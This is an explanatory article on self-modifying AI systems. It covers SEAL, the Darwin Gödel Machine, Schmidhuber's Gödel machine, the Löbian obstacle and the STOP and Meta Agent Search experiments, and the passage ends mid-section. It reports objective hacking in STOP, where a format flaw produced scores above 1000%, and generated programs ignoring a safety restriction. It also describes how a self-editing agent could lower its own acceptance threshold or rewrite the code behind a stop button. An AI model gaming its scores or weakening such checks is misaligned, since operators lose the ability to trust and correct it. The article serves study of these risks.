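# Self-editing language models and coding agents that rewrite their own code

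## What can change in an AI system, and who decides

A self-modifying AI system writes or specifies lasting changes to itself. It may change the numbers its model learned in training, or the ordinary software around the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces one root of the idea to the 1960s, when I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design more capable successors. Working systems of limited scope now exist. SEAL, a language model from MIT, writes the data for its own retraining, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, edits its own program.

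Scientists and campaigners have proposed forbidding some forms of self-improvement. In March 2024, scientists from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) declared in Beijing that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" (IDAIS, *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Three civil-society groups used the UN General Assembly of September 2026 to urge limits on recursive self-improvement, in which each version of a system helps to produce the next (AI Safety Connect, *Statement on RSI 2026*, 2026). Four days later, Brakel called for such limits immediately on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group (*We must pressure AI companies*, 2026). By then, the US congressman Ro Khanna was planning a bill with criminal penalties that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan,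 *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, 2026, citing CNBC).

Whether rules of this kind would cover SEAL, the Darwin Gödel Machine, or an office assistant that saves notes for next week depends on which part of the system changes and who decides whether the change stays.

### Models, weights and training

A foundation model is a large pretrained model, such as a language model, that developers use to build other systems. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each node in its neural network affects the next. With different weights, the model can give a different reply to the same sentence.

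Training sets the weights. To train a language model, a program takes a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. One step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where the loss L measures the error, ∇L points in the direction in which L rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

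A frozen model is one whose weights do not change during an experiment. For example, a chatbot that uses a frozen model has the same weights after answering a thousand questions as it had before.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. A manufacturer might fine-tune a general language model on ten thousand of its own repair reports so that the model handles the firm's part names correctly. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of copying example answers from the training data. Each attempt gets a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, the reward might be 1 if the model writes a program that passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't.

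Researchers usually measure the result with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, they might collect 100 real bug reports, run hidden tests on each attempted repair, and score the system by the share of repairs that pass. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a passing test checks only selected behaviour, and code that passes may still be badly made or insecure.

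### Scaffolds and coding agents

A foundation model by itself turns an input into an output and keeps nothing from one call to the next. A task with many steps therefore needs a scaffold, the ordinary software around the model that provides prompts, tools, memory and control logic. Many authors call it a harness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly distinguishes an AI model, which processes inputs and generates outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components into something people can use.

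Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. They divide the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The agent runs in a loop. The scaffold combines the standing prompt, the task and any stored notes into a text and sends it to the model. If the output contains a tool request, the scaffold's code runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the scaffold reaches a step limit.

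*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent slightly differently, into a language model, a prompt, code that routes tool requests, code that extracts the answer, and a grader that scores it. The grader's location matters a good deal when an agent edits itself, because the agent may be able to change a scoring program in its own folder but not one on a machine it cannot access.

A coding agent is a model with a scaffold that lets it read, write and run code. Given a bug report, it might open the relevant files, change a line, run the tests, use the error message to choose another change, and stop when the tests pass. The scaffold is also code, so an agent with access to the right files can alter itself with the same skills it uses to repair a customer's program.

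### Three places where a change can land

A change to an AI system can alter its weights, its scaffold or its improvement procedure, which includes everything that governs how changes are proposed, tested, selected and kept.

An agent usually changes its own weights indirectly. It produces training material, such as example answers, scores or records of its attempts, and a training program uses this to compute the new weights. Ren and colleagues describe this route as slow and expensive, with stable effects across the model's behaviour. SEAL uses this route. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) classes it as a case in which text generated by the model drives a lasting update of the weights.

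An agent with the right permissions can edit the scaffold directly by rewriting a prompt or a function and saving the file, and the next run uses the new version. Ren and colleagues consider such changes faster and easier to reverse, but more dependent on context. Hebbar and colleagues place the Darwin Gödel Machine in this category because its model stays fixed.

To separate the improvement procedure from the rest, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, imagine a coding agent that keeps submitting patches without testing them, and give it three possible remedies:

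- It adds a standing instruction to its prompt to run the tests before every submission. The weights stay as they were, and later tasks go differently because of the new instruction.
- It revises the rule that selects examples for the model's next training run, so that more of them show a missed test and its correction. This changes how later versions learn.
- It revises the procedure that revises the selection rule. The old procedure counted failures and proposed a single adjustment; the new one searches among several candidate rules.

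Pu and colleagues use the word "recursive" only for the part of the process in which an agent applies the last remedy and then uses the revised procedure in later rounds. In their notation, h is the agent's way of doing tasks, B is the set of choices that govern its learning, and U is the procedure that revises those choices. In each round, the agent first learns from new experience E, so that new h = Learn(h, E; B). It then uses feedback F to compute (new B, new U) = U(B, new h, F). U appears on both sides of the second equation because it also produces its own replacement. In all three versions of the example, the task objective, acceptance criteria and budget come from outside the agent and do not change.

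The improvement procedure is defined more by what it does than by where it is stored. Its instructions may be in the same folder as the rest of the scaffold, and the model that drafts changes may also do the agent's daily work. Pu and colleagues therefore classify components by function. A prompt that guides work on tasks belongs to h, and a prompt that guides how updates are made or chosen belongs to B. A shared prompt may do both.

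### What counts as self-modification

Self-modification means a lasting change to a system's weights or scaffold that the system itself writes or specifies, whether or not the change helps. Many changes inside an agent don't count because they don't last. While it works, an agent builds up intermediate plans and a record of the conversation, which can completely alter its next action. Ren and colleagues treat these as temporary because the agent normally discards them when the task ends. Pu and colleagues give the example of a reminder to run the tests that applies only to the current submission.

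A lasting change need not be permanent, since an operator may undo it later. Zhou and colleagues also require that the agent use the stored update in later work. The category is still wide because it includes memory, which is part of the scaffold. For example, an assistant that saves a note about a user's files and acts on it the next week has modified itself in a small way.

The change must also be to the agent itself. Zhou and colleagues separate the program under repair from the agent that repairs it. By their test, searching for better algorithms, as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does, is by itself ordinary task-solving. An agent that fixes a bug in a spare copy of its own source code has edited an ordinary program, but the edit becomes a modification of the agent if the operator then runs the agent from that copy.

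Whether a system modifies itself depends on what counts as part of the system. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, holds that a model altered only by an outside trainer does not modify itself. The same update may qualify as self-modification if the system is defined to include both the model and its training program. Koch asks authors to state which system they mean, and warns that a wider definition does not give the model any more power over itself. The warning applies to loose descriptions such as "a model that retrains itself", because a separate program often does the retraining.

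Self-improvement is self-modification that raises performance on a stated measure. Zhou and colleagues define the gain as the new agent's score minus the old agent's score, averaged over a set of tasks, with the same budget for both. The tasks have to represent the work for which someone claims the improvement. A changed agent may behave quite differently without performing better, and a lesson from one successful repair may be wrong for the next. *AskALCF* (2026), which concerns a support system for supercomputer users, cites evidence that small changes to a prompt can interact with the randomness of a model's output and produce apparent gains that do not recur. Its remedy is to compare results against a fixed reference and control for variation between runs.

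### Four questions for comparing systems

Four questions bring out the differences between systems that all go by the name of self-improving AI:

1. What changes: the weights, the scaffold or the improvement procedure?
2. Who or what proposes the change?
3. Who or what decides whether the system keeps it?
4. Who set the goal, and who can stop the run?

The first three follow Koch's distinction between the thing modified, the mechanism that modifies it and the criterion for retaining the result. In a simple system, one component may fill several of these roles, so it is useful to ask about each role separately. Zhou and colleagues likewise distinguish a proposed version of an agent from an adopted one, since a proposal may be accepted, revised or discarded.

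Systems differ widely in who or what decides whether to accept a change. In *AskALCF*, human reviewers keep authority over every change that reaches the working service. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, leave acceptance to scripts. Their agent's language model stays fixed but drafts changes to its scaffold, the repository of source code around it. The scripts check that the new version compiles, loads its components and passes a short trial of its main functions. If it fails, the previous version stays in place. People wrote these checks, but no person has to approve each change, and the checks do not measure whether the new agent works better.

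The fourth question concerns the operator, the person or organisation that runs the system and can approve, refuse or stop a change. An operator can hold this power without taking part in any individual change. Pu and colleagues insist on practical means to inspect, redirect, interrupt or correct a system, and they see a particular danger where the improvement procedure can alter how changes are audited or undone. For example, a stop button is less useful to an operator if the system's next version can rewrite the code behind it.

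### An example: an agent adds a search tool

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on a frozen model. Its scaffold is a folder of Python files containing a standing prompt and three tools, for opening files, editing files and running the tests. In large projects, the agent uses most of its permitted steps opening files one after another to find where a function is defined.

The operator starts an improvement run. A script sends the model the records of failed tasks and the agent's own source code, with a request for one useful change. The model returns a function that lists every file and line containing a given word, an entry for it in the tool list, and a sentence for the prompt about when to use it. The script applies the change to a copy of the folder. It then runs the old and new agents, with the same step limit, on 50 bug reports that were not used to produce the change. Its rule is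 to install the new agent if it repairs at least three more bugs than the old one. The old agent repairs 21 and the new one 26, so the script installs the new one.

The scaffold's tools and prompt change, while the model's weights and the improvement procedure's instructions and rule stay the same. The search tool may still affect later self-modification, since the agent can now search its own source code more quickly for other things to change.

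The answer would be different if details of the story changed. If the agent had typed a search command during one repair and saved nothing afterwards, the change would have ended with the task. If the agent had added a search box to a customer's text editor, it would have changed the customer's program but not itself. If the model had written 200 examples of efficient searching and a training program had fine-tuned the model on them, the change would have been in the weights.

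The agent proposes the change in response to a general request. If an engineer had specifically asked for a text-search tool, the agent would only have written the code for the engineer's idea.

**Who decides whether to keep the new version?** The script decides, using a rule that the operator wrote beforehand, so the operator has approved how changes are chosen but may never have seen this one. Alternatively, the script could only recommend the new version, and an engineer would read the code before installing it.

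The rule is also weaker evidence of self-improvement than it looks. The repair rate rises from 42% to 52%, but treating the two runs as independent samples gives a standard error of about ten percentage points for the difference, as large as the gain. The company knows that its agent modified itself, but it would need repeated runs on more bug reports for firmer evidence of whether the agent improved.

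**Who set the goal, and who can stop the run?** The operator chose bug repair as the goal, picked the 50 reports and can end the process at any time. That control depends on whether the agent can edit the test script and its threshold. If both are outside the folder the agent may edit, the test stays the same whatever the agent proposes. If the threshold is inside that folder, a later change could lower it from three extra repairs to none. The agent would then be setting part of the standard for its own changes.

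## The Gödel machine (2003): change only after proof

The company in the search-tool example installed its new agent because of a test result that could easily have been due to chance. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) sets a far stricter condition. It describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving from axioms that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

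The idea of machines that improve machines dates back to Good's 1965 "intelligence explosion". Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, regard the Gödel machine as the strictest mathematical form of such recursive self-improvement. Schmidhuber had worked on the subject since his 1987 diploma thesis. It applied genetic programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection, to the methods of variation themselves. In the 1990s he and his colleagues built learners that could alter their own learning rules. Their "success-story algorithm" periodically checked whether reward had come in faster since each change, and undid the changes that failed this test.

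Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine to prove that a change would help before making it. One reason was that if the goal is reward over a whole lifetime, fully testing one behaviour takes that whole lifetime and leaves no time to try another.

### The program, the goal and the axioms

Any conventional computer can become a Gödel machine by loading the right software, as Schmidhuber explains in a piece for the website Serious Science. The machine runs once, for T time steps, and T may be unknown. Its memory at step t is a string of bits, s(t), which includes the clock, the latest input from the environment, the output and the program p. At the start, p has two parts that run side by side. The problem solver, e, deals with the environment and may be quite poor at it. In a robot, e might be a standard reinforcement learning program that chooses motor commands. The proof searcher looks for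 useful rewrites of p.

A utility function u defines the goal. In Schmidhuber's main example, it is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its lifetime:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r(τ) is the reward at step τ and Env is the state of the environment. E_μ is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities under a distribution μ. The designer may know only that μ belongs to some set. A designer could choose another goal, such as worst-case reward, as long as formal language can express it. Since u covers only the remaining steps, time spent searching for proofs leaves less time to earn reward.

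To prove anything about u, the searcher needs axioms, and p contains them from the beginning. They describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the memory (for example, the pointer to the current instruction goes up by one at each step unless a certain bit signals a jump);
- rewards and costs (for example, total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1);
- the environment, where the assumptions can range from "some computable probability distribution" to complete predictability;
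- the initial contents of the memory, including the text of p itself;
- the utility function, along with the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability.

Schmidhuber points out that including a description of p in p causes no fundamental problem, even though the description would seem to need a description of itself. His reason is that a piece of software can include a program that prints all of that software.

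### How a proof triggers a rewrite

The searcher runs programs that produce proofs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. A technique can read any part of the memory and place a candidate rewrite in a variable named switchprog. It can build its proof only through a fixed set of instructions, such as one that appends an axiom and one that applies a rule of inference to two earlier theorems. None of these instructions can append an invalid step, so the finished proof needs no separate verification. Another instruction lets the machine reason from what it observes by copying part of the memory into the proof as a theorem with a time label, for example that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555.

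Each technique aims at a target theorem about a single bit, switchbit, which starts at 0:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

In words, expected utility at time t₁ is higher if the machine hands control to switchprog than if it keeps running p, which would continue searching for other rewrites. Time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time.

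An instruction called check() tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of a target theorem, and whether enough time remains before t₁. For example, if the proof is ready at step 7,000,000 and t₁ is step 7,000,050, but the check takes 80 steps, the theorem has come too late and the rewrite doesn't start. If both tests pass, check() sets switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and starts switchprog. No other instruction can set the bit or start the rewrite.

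The new code can then overwrite all of p, including the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms and even u. It cannot change parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. Schmidhuber's examples range from giving e a larger share of processor time to deleting the proof searcher, which a machine may do if its best course is to repeat one action forever. In another example, a machine with a lifetime of a hundred years may spend ten of them building faster hardware. The machine can replace u only after proving that the replacement is useful under the present u. This is Schmidhuber's answer to readers who worried that it could adopt a bogus function that promises huge rewards. A person writes the original u and the axioms, but the design doesn't include human approval of rewrites.

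### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem rules out the risk that the machine makes a small improvement and misses a large one, even though the target theorem appears to concern only one rewrite. If the axioms are consistent and u is formally defined, then whenever the proof of a target theorem triggers a rewrite, starting that rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative later.

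The proof relies on the fact that p includes the searcher. If switchbit stays at 0, the machine continues to run p, so the utility of continuing already includes the effects of every rewrite the searcher would later find and carry out, as well as the time lost in waiting. Suppose the current switchprog leads to an expected reward of 100, while p, left running, would soon find a rewrite that leads to 120. The target theorem would then amount to 100 > 120, which is false, so correct axioms yield no proof of it and the machine goes on searching.

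The same reasoning applies to changes to the improvement procedure. If switchprog alters the proof searcher, switchprog's utility includes the effects of everything the altered searcher will do. A proof of the target theorem therefore also covers the later rewrites and the rewrites that those make possible. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the "meta-levels" into one.

"Globally optimal" here means optimal among the rewrites that this particular searcher would reach in the time it has, even if a far better program exists that it would never find. The guarantee also depends on the axioms being consistent and true. From inconsistent axioms the machine could prove anything, including a target theorem for a rewrite that wipes its memory. Consistent axioms can still be false. If they set a robot's battery life at ten hours when it is really six, the machine may prove the benefit of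 a plan that leaves the robot stranded.

Schmidhuber also offers a weaker target theorem that replaces > with ≥. The machine then changes itself once it has proved that the change will not make things worse, and the optimality theorem guarantees only that switching is at least as good as waiting. He applies this version to an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and shops that close at 8.30. The agent has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that it should set off now and settle the details on the way.

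### Sharing time among proof techniques

The initial searcher has to divide its time among infinitely many proof techniques, most of them useless. Schmidhuber's method, Bias-Optimal Proof Search, gives each technique w a prior probability P(w). If the programming language has K instructions and w is l(w) instructions long, P(w) can be K^(−l(w)), which favours short techniques. The search proceeds in phases i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase i, it runs each technique with P(w) ≥ 2^(−i) for at most 2^i × P(w) steps, then erases whatever that technique wrote in its workspace.

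In a language with four instructions, for example, a technique three instructions long has P(w) = 1/64. It first runs in phase 6, for a single step, then gets 16 steps in phase 10 and 1,024 in phase 16. If it needs 1,000 steps to prove a target theorem, it succeeds in phase 16. All the techniques in phase i together use at most 2^i steps, so the whole search through phase 16 takes fewer than 2^17 steps, or about 131,000, not counting the time for erasing.

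In general, a technique that needs f steps takes the searcher on the order of f/P(w) steps to find and run. The factor 1/P(w) doesn't grow with the difficulty of the theorem, so the search has the best possible order of complexity. But the factor can still be very large. For a technique of 100 instructions in the same small language, it is 4^100, or more than 10^60.

Schmidhuber criticises earlier universal methods by Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter for constant slowdowns of this kind, which he puts at far more than 10^1000. Their search procedures are fixed, so the slowdown is permanent. A Gödel machine can in principle rewrite its own searcher, but it must find its first rewrite with the slow searcher it starts with. Schmidhuber ends the paper by asking which generally useful theorems a designer should add to the axioms so that the machine need not prove them from scratch.

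### A worked example: doubling a subroutine's speed

A proof of the target theorem only has to show which utility is larger, without calculating either. Schmidhuber suggests that this may be easy when a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, because making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime. He gives no figures, but invented ones can illustrate what such a proof involves.

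Suppose that 10^12 steps remain and that the subroutine would use a fifth of them, or 2 × 10^11. The new version does the same work in half the steps, and installing it takes 10^6 steps. The change therefore saves 10^11 steps and takes 10^6, compared with never making it. It would still save more steps than it takes if only a little more than 10^7 steps remained.

The comparison in the target theorem is different, because the old searcher may find the same rewrite again if it keeps running. Suppose finding it again would take another 10^9 steps. The machine then uses the 10^6 steps whether it switches now or later, so switching now gains only what the faster subroutine saves during the delay. That is half of a fifth of 10^9, or 10^8 steps, which is still a gain but only a thousandth of the earlier figure.

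Saving steps does not by itself justify the change. The machine must prove that the new subroutine gives the same results as the old one in half the time, and that the freed steps raise expected reward. If those steps go to the problem solver, and the axioms imply that each extra million steps there earns at least one unit of reward, then 10^8 steps add at least 100 units and a proof is feasible. If the reward arrives once a day whatever the machine does, the extra steps add nothing. The strict inequality is then false, and only the "not worse" version would permit the change.

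### Improvements without proofs

Gödel showed in 1931 that any formal system that includes arithmetic is either inconsistent or leaves some true statements unprovable. Some of those statements may be target theorems, so even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine would have to ignore some rewrites that would help. One can construct environments and utility functions for which it can never prove any target theorem. A machine with limited time and memory also misses every improvement whose proof is too long for it to find.

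Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this because, he argues, humans cannot do much either where no proof exists. That is a fair reply for mathematicians, but engineers routinely adopt changes that they have tested and never proved. His framework does allow some use of evidence, since the machine can enter its observations as theorems and use the axioms of probability to prove that a change has a higher expected value. But the axioms must then specify in advance which environments are possible and, for many such proofs, how probable each one is. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs difficult to obtain for learning systems with noisy measurements, so in *Statistical Gödel Machines* they test each change statistically instead.

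A related objection follows from Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's input-output behaviour has a given non-trivial property. "Better than the present program" is such a property. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a gate, a procedure that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed replacement for the present program p. They show how to construct a program q that any such gate misjudges. Suppose that p outputs 0 and that an output of 1 would be an improvement. Let q be a program that runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a program no better than p or rejects an improvement.

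Therefore, no gate can accept every improvement and nothing else. This holds even for a gate that makes random choices and need only be right with probability 2/3 in each case. Moser and colleagues prove a similar result for a search procedure that only has to pick one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one.

The Gödel machine is compatible with these results because Schmidhuber never promised that it would find every improvement. It accepts only rewrites it can prove useful, so it misses some that would help. He answered the objection from Rice's theorem by saying that the machine ignores any rewrite whose utility is undecidable. He added that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime.

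Moser and colleagues partly support this last point. If the gate uses a score that it can compute in a fixed number of steps, it can run every proposal on a finite list and find one that improves the score. But they also construct a chain of updates in which each update raises this bounded score and lowers the true score. A gate could avoid this mismatch by simulating the rest of the machine's lifetime, but the simulation might well take as long as that lifetime.

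The machine would remain within the ordinary limits of computation even after a long series of proved improvements. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes proving that a rewrite raises utility from proving that the agent can now decide questions previously beyond its resources.

Readers also asked Schmidhuber whether automated theorem-proving was too hard, since the AI systems of the time needed human help with any non-trivial theorem. He replied that some proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, already relied heavily on computer search. Automated provers have improved enormously since then, so the objection is now much weaker. Writing the axioms now looks harder than proving theorems from them. A mathematical conjecture comes with exact definitions, but nobody has exact axioms for a household or a software company's customers.

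### Trusting a successor that uses the same proof system

In the worked example, the machine could also put the freed steps back into the search for proofs. Those steps are useful only if the later rewrites are good, so the machine needs some reason to trust proofs that its successor has yet to find. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that this trust is hard to justify even though the successor uses the same axioms and rules. They named the difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats.

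*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), works through the problem for a design close to Schmidhuber's. The agent has a default action and a component that suggests alternatives. It follows a suggestion only if the component proves, in a formal theory T, that the expected utility is at least as high as that of the default. An outside observer who believes what T proves can see that this is safe, because the agent always takes either the default or an action that T proves to be no worse.

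Now suppose that the agent considers building a successor of the same design, and has to make this argument inside T. From the successor's code, it can prove that the successor will depart from its default only when it has a proof. To conclude that the resulting actions will be good, it needs a further principle, for every relevant statement φ:

If T proves φ, then φ is true.

When φ is the false statement 0 = 1, the principle amounts to the claim that T is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem (1955) is stronger: if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for some φ, then T already proves φ. A theory that proved this principle for every φ would therefore prove every φ, including the absurd statement that the default action is the worst one possible.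 The argument fails for an ordinary, consistent theory, so the agent cannot use it to justify even an obviously harmless rewrite.

Trusting a successor too much causes a different problem. Suppose an agent's only goal is to press a button, no matter when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will, so it can safely wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares see the Löbian obstacle as its counterpart, because an agent that cannot trust its successor's reasoning has to press the button itself.

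They conclude that Gödel machines "run afoul of the Löbian obstacle". A machine considering a rewrite into another Gödel machine with the same theory cannot prove that the new machine's theory is consistent. The strict inequality in the target theorem creates a stranger problem. The machine cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory can prove anything, so the machine might by luck justify and carry out the best possible plan. Because it cannot exclude this outcome if it leaves its code unchanged, it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

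The Global Optimality Theorem still holds despite this argument, because it applies only once the machine has found a proof. But such proofs may not exist, especially for rewrites that keep the searcher running. The machine does seem able to prove some target theorems. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which repeatedly pressing a lever earns the highest possible reward, while the initial program is still in a long set-up phase that earns nothing. Suppose switchprog would start pressing within 5 steps, and the old program has 1,000 steps of set-up left. The machine can simulate those 1,000 steps, observe that they earn nothing, and note that no program can earn more than the maximum afterwards. This proves that switching is better, and the proof doesn't depend on trusting any later proofs. However, the example doesn't resolve the doubt about rewrites that keep the searcher running, because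 a program that presses a lever forever has no need to improve itself again.

Researchers have tried several ways around the obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a series of theories, each with an extra axiom that lets an agent trust proofs in the theory below. An agent that starts with the theory T₇ can justify a successor that uses T₆, and so on down to T₀, but after those seven rewrites it can't justify another. Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of theories in which an agent using one theory can always trust the next, though only for a restricted class of statements. The class includes safety claims such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world", where a computation can check each moment separately. An agent with suitably discounted rewards could use this sequence to justify any number of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares had difficulty applying their techniques to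 the Gödel machine, and they left a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests a simpler approach, restricting which parts of its source code the machine may rewrite. This makes the problem of trust easier, but gives up the point of Schmidhuber's design, which was that the machine could change any of its code. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead weakens the agent's logic of belief so that Löb's theorem no longer follows.

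Another way around the obstacle is for agents to reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to such agents, and they sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. Schmidhuber had also considered a probabilistic version of his machine, because real hardware makes errors. But probabilistic systems can still have the opposite failure. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier one, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

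### Attempts to build a Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's group tried to turn the design into working software. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked on this in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), and Bas Steunebrink, a postdoctoral researcher in the group, described his progress in a MIRI interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). His version had a Solver that did useful work, a Searcher that looked for provably good changes, and a Scheduler that divided time between them. The Searcher could read and rewrite all three.

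To run them, Steunebrink wrote Sleight, a programming system that lets code inspect and alter its own source, its variables and the record of which functions are running. Sleight splits a program's operation into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two, which gave the program about 50 million chances per second to inspect itself on an ordinary desktop computer. A process could easily cripple itself but could not crash the underlying system. Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved.

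The proofs were still missing. Steunebrink was working on a description of Sleight's operations inside a program that Sleight runs, which corresponds to the hardware axioms in Schmidhuber's design. He named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. He was also curious how well automated provers would work, because they commonly assume that facts don't change during a proof, and here the facts included the prover's own changing memory. He was not too optimistic that anyone could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait. He thought developers might have to test and correct such systems as they grew, much as adults do with children. Meanwhile, he was working on a different architecture.

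No full Gödel machine exists. Zhang and colleagues prove that a certain class of self-inspecting programs is equivalent to one, but they find no evidence that current language models can inspect themselves as completely as the equivalence proof requires. The practical systems in their survey, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, judge changes by measured results, without the original Gödel machine's guarantee.

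## Early language-model systems that rewrote their own programs (2023 to April 2025)

Steunebrink's Sleight let a program rewrite all of its own code, but the program still needed a way to find good changes. Ren and colleagues describe how earlier self-improving programs had to search huge spaces of low-level instructions or raw weights. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but its user had to remove the unproductive ones by hand.

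A language model trained on a large amount of code makes this search far smaller. It can read a program, consider a goal stated in English, and write a plausible new version. A test can then replace a proof. Zhou and colleagues consider software especially suitable for this because running a program gives a concrete result and error messages help locate faults.

Between 2023 and April 2025, four research systems rewrote their own programs. All four kept their language models frozen and changed only the code and prompts around the models.

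### An improver that rewrites itself

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short program called an improver. An improver I takes a program s, a function u that scores programs, and a language model L, and returns a new program, I(u, s, L), that ideally has a higher score. The first version, or seed improver, prompts the model for several better versions of s and returns the one with the highest score.

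An improver is also a program, so it can take its own code as s. To do this it needs a score for improvers, and STOP uses the average score of the programs that an improver produces:

û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over a set of tasks

Each round then applies the current improver to itself: I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L).

The main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten bits, labeled by whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd or even. Some labels are wrong, and a program has to predict the labels of new strings. In each round, the current improver prompted GPT-4 for new versions of the improver's code. It tested each version by having it improve a weak parity program and measuring the accuracy of the result. The prompts for rewriting the improver did not include the parity puzzle, so GPT-4 could not tailor the code to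 it.

The seed improver scored about 61%, and the average over five runs rose during the first three rounds. The stronger evidence comes from five other tasks. Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers, after four rounds, and compared it with the seed improver without any further changes:

| Task | Seed improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a logical formula (3-SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
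| Parity without noise | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Dividing a network to cut the most links (maxcut) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

GPT-4 often proposed standard search methods, such as keeping a list of the best attempts and working on several of them. It also proposed some hopeless ones, such as changing random characters in a program. The weaker GPT-3.5 also proposed reasonable methods but often implemented them badly, and only 3 of its 25 runs produced a gain of at least 3%.

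An early version of the parity score also had a flaw, which gave an accuracy of more than 1000% to a program that returned its predictions in an unexpected format. This is a simple case of objective hacking, or raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In a separate trial of 10,000 attempts, under 1% of the generated programs ignored a safety restriction.

STOP could change part of its own improvement procedure, because it could edit the improver's whole program, including the prompt and the method of choosing among candidates. The model's weights, the scoring functions, the tasks and the number of rounds stayed fixed. Zelikman and colleagues say this is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes.

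### A fixed meta agent that designs other agents

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, gave the design work to a separate meta agent, an agent whose job is to create or modify other agents. Their method, Meta Agent Search, keeps an archive of agents and their scores. It starts with known designs, such as one that asks a model to reason step by step and one in which several models debate. The loop has four steps:

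1. The meta agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent and writes the code.
2. It reviews the design twice to check that the idea is new.
3. A program tests the new agent on a set of validation questions. If the code fails to run, the meta agent gets up to five attempts to repair it.
4. The program adds the agent and its score to the archive, and the loop begins again.

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) calls this general pattern "sample-evaluate-iterate". The meta agent writes only one function, which takes a question and returns an answer. The function can contain any arrangement of prompts, model calls and ordinary code.

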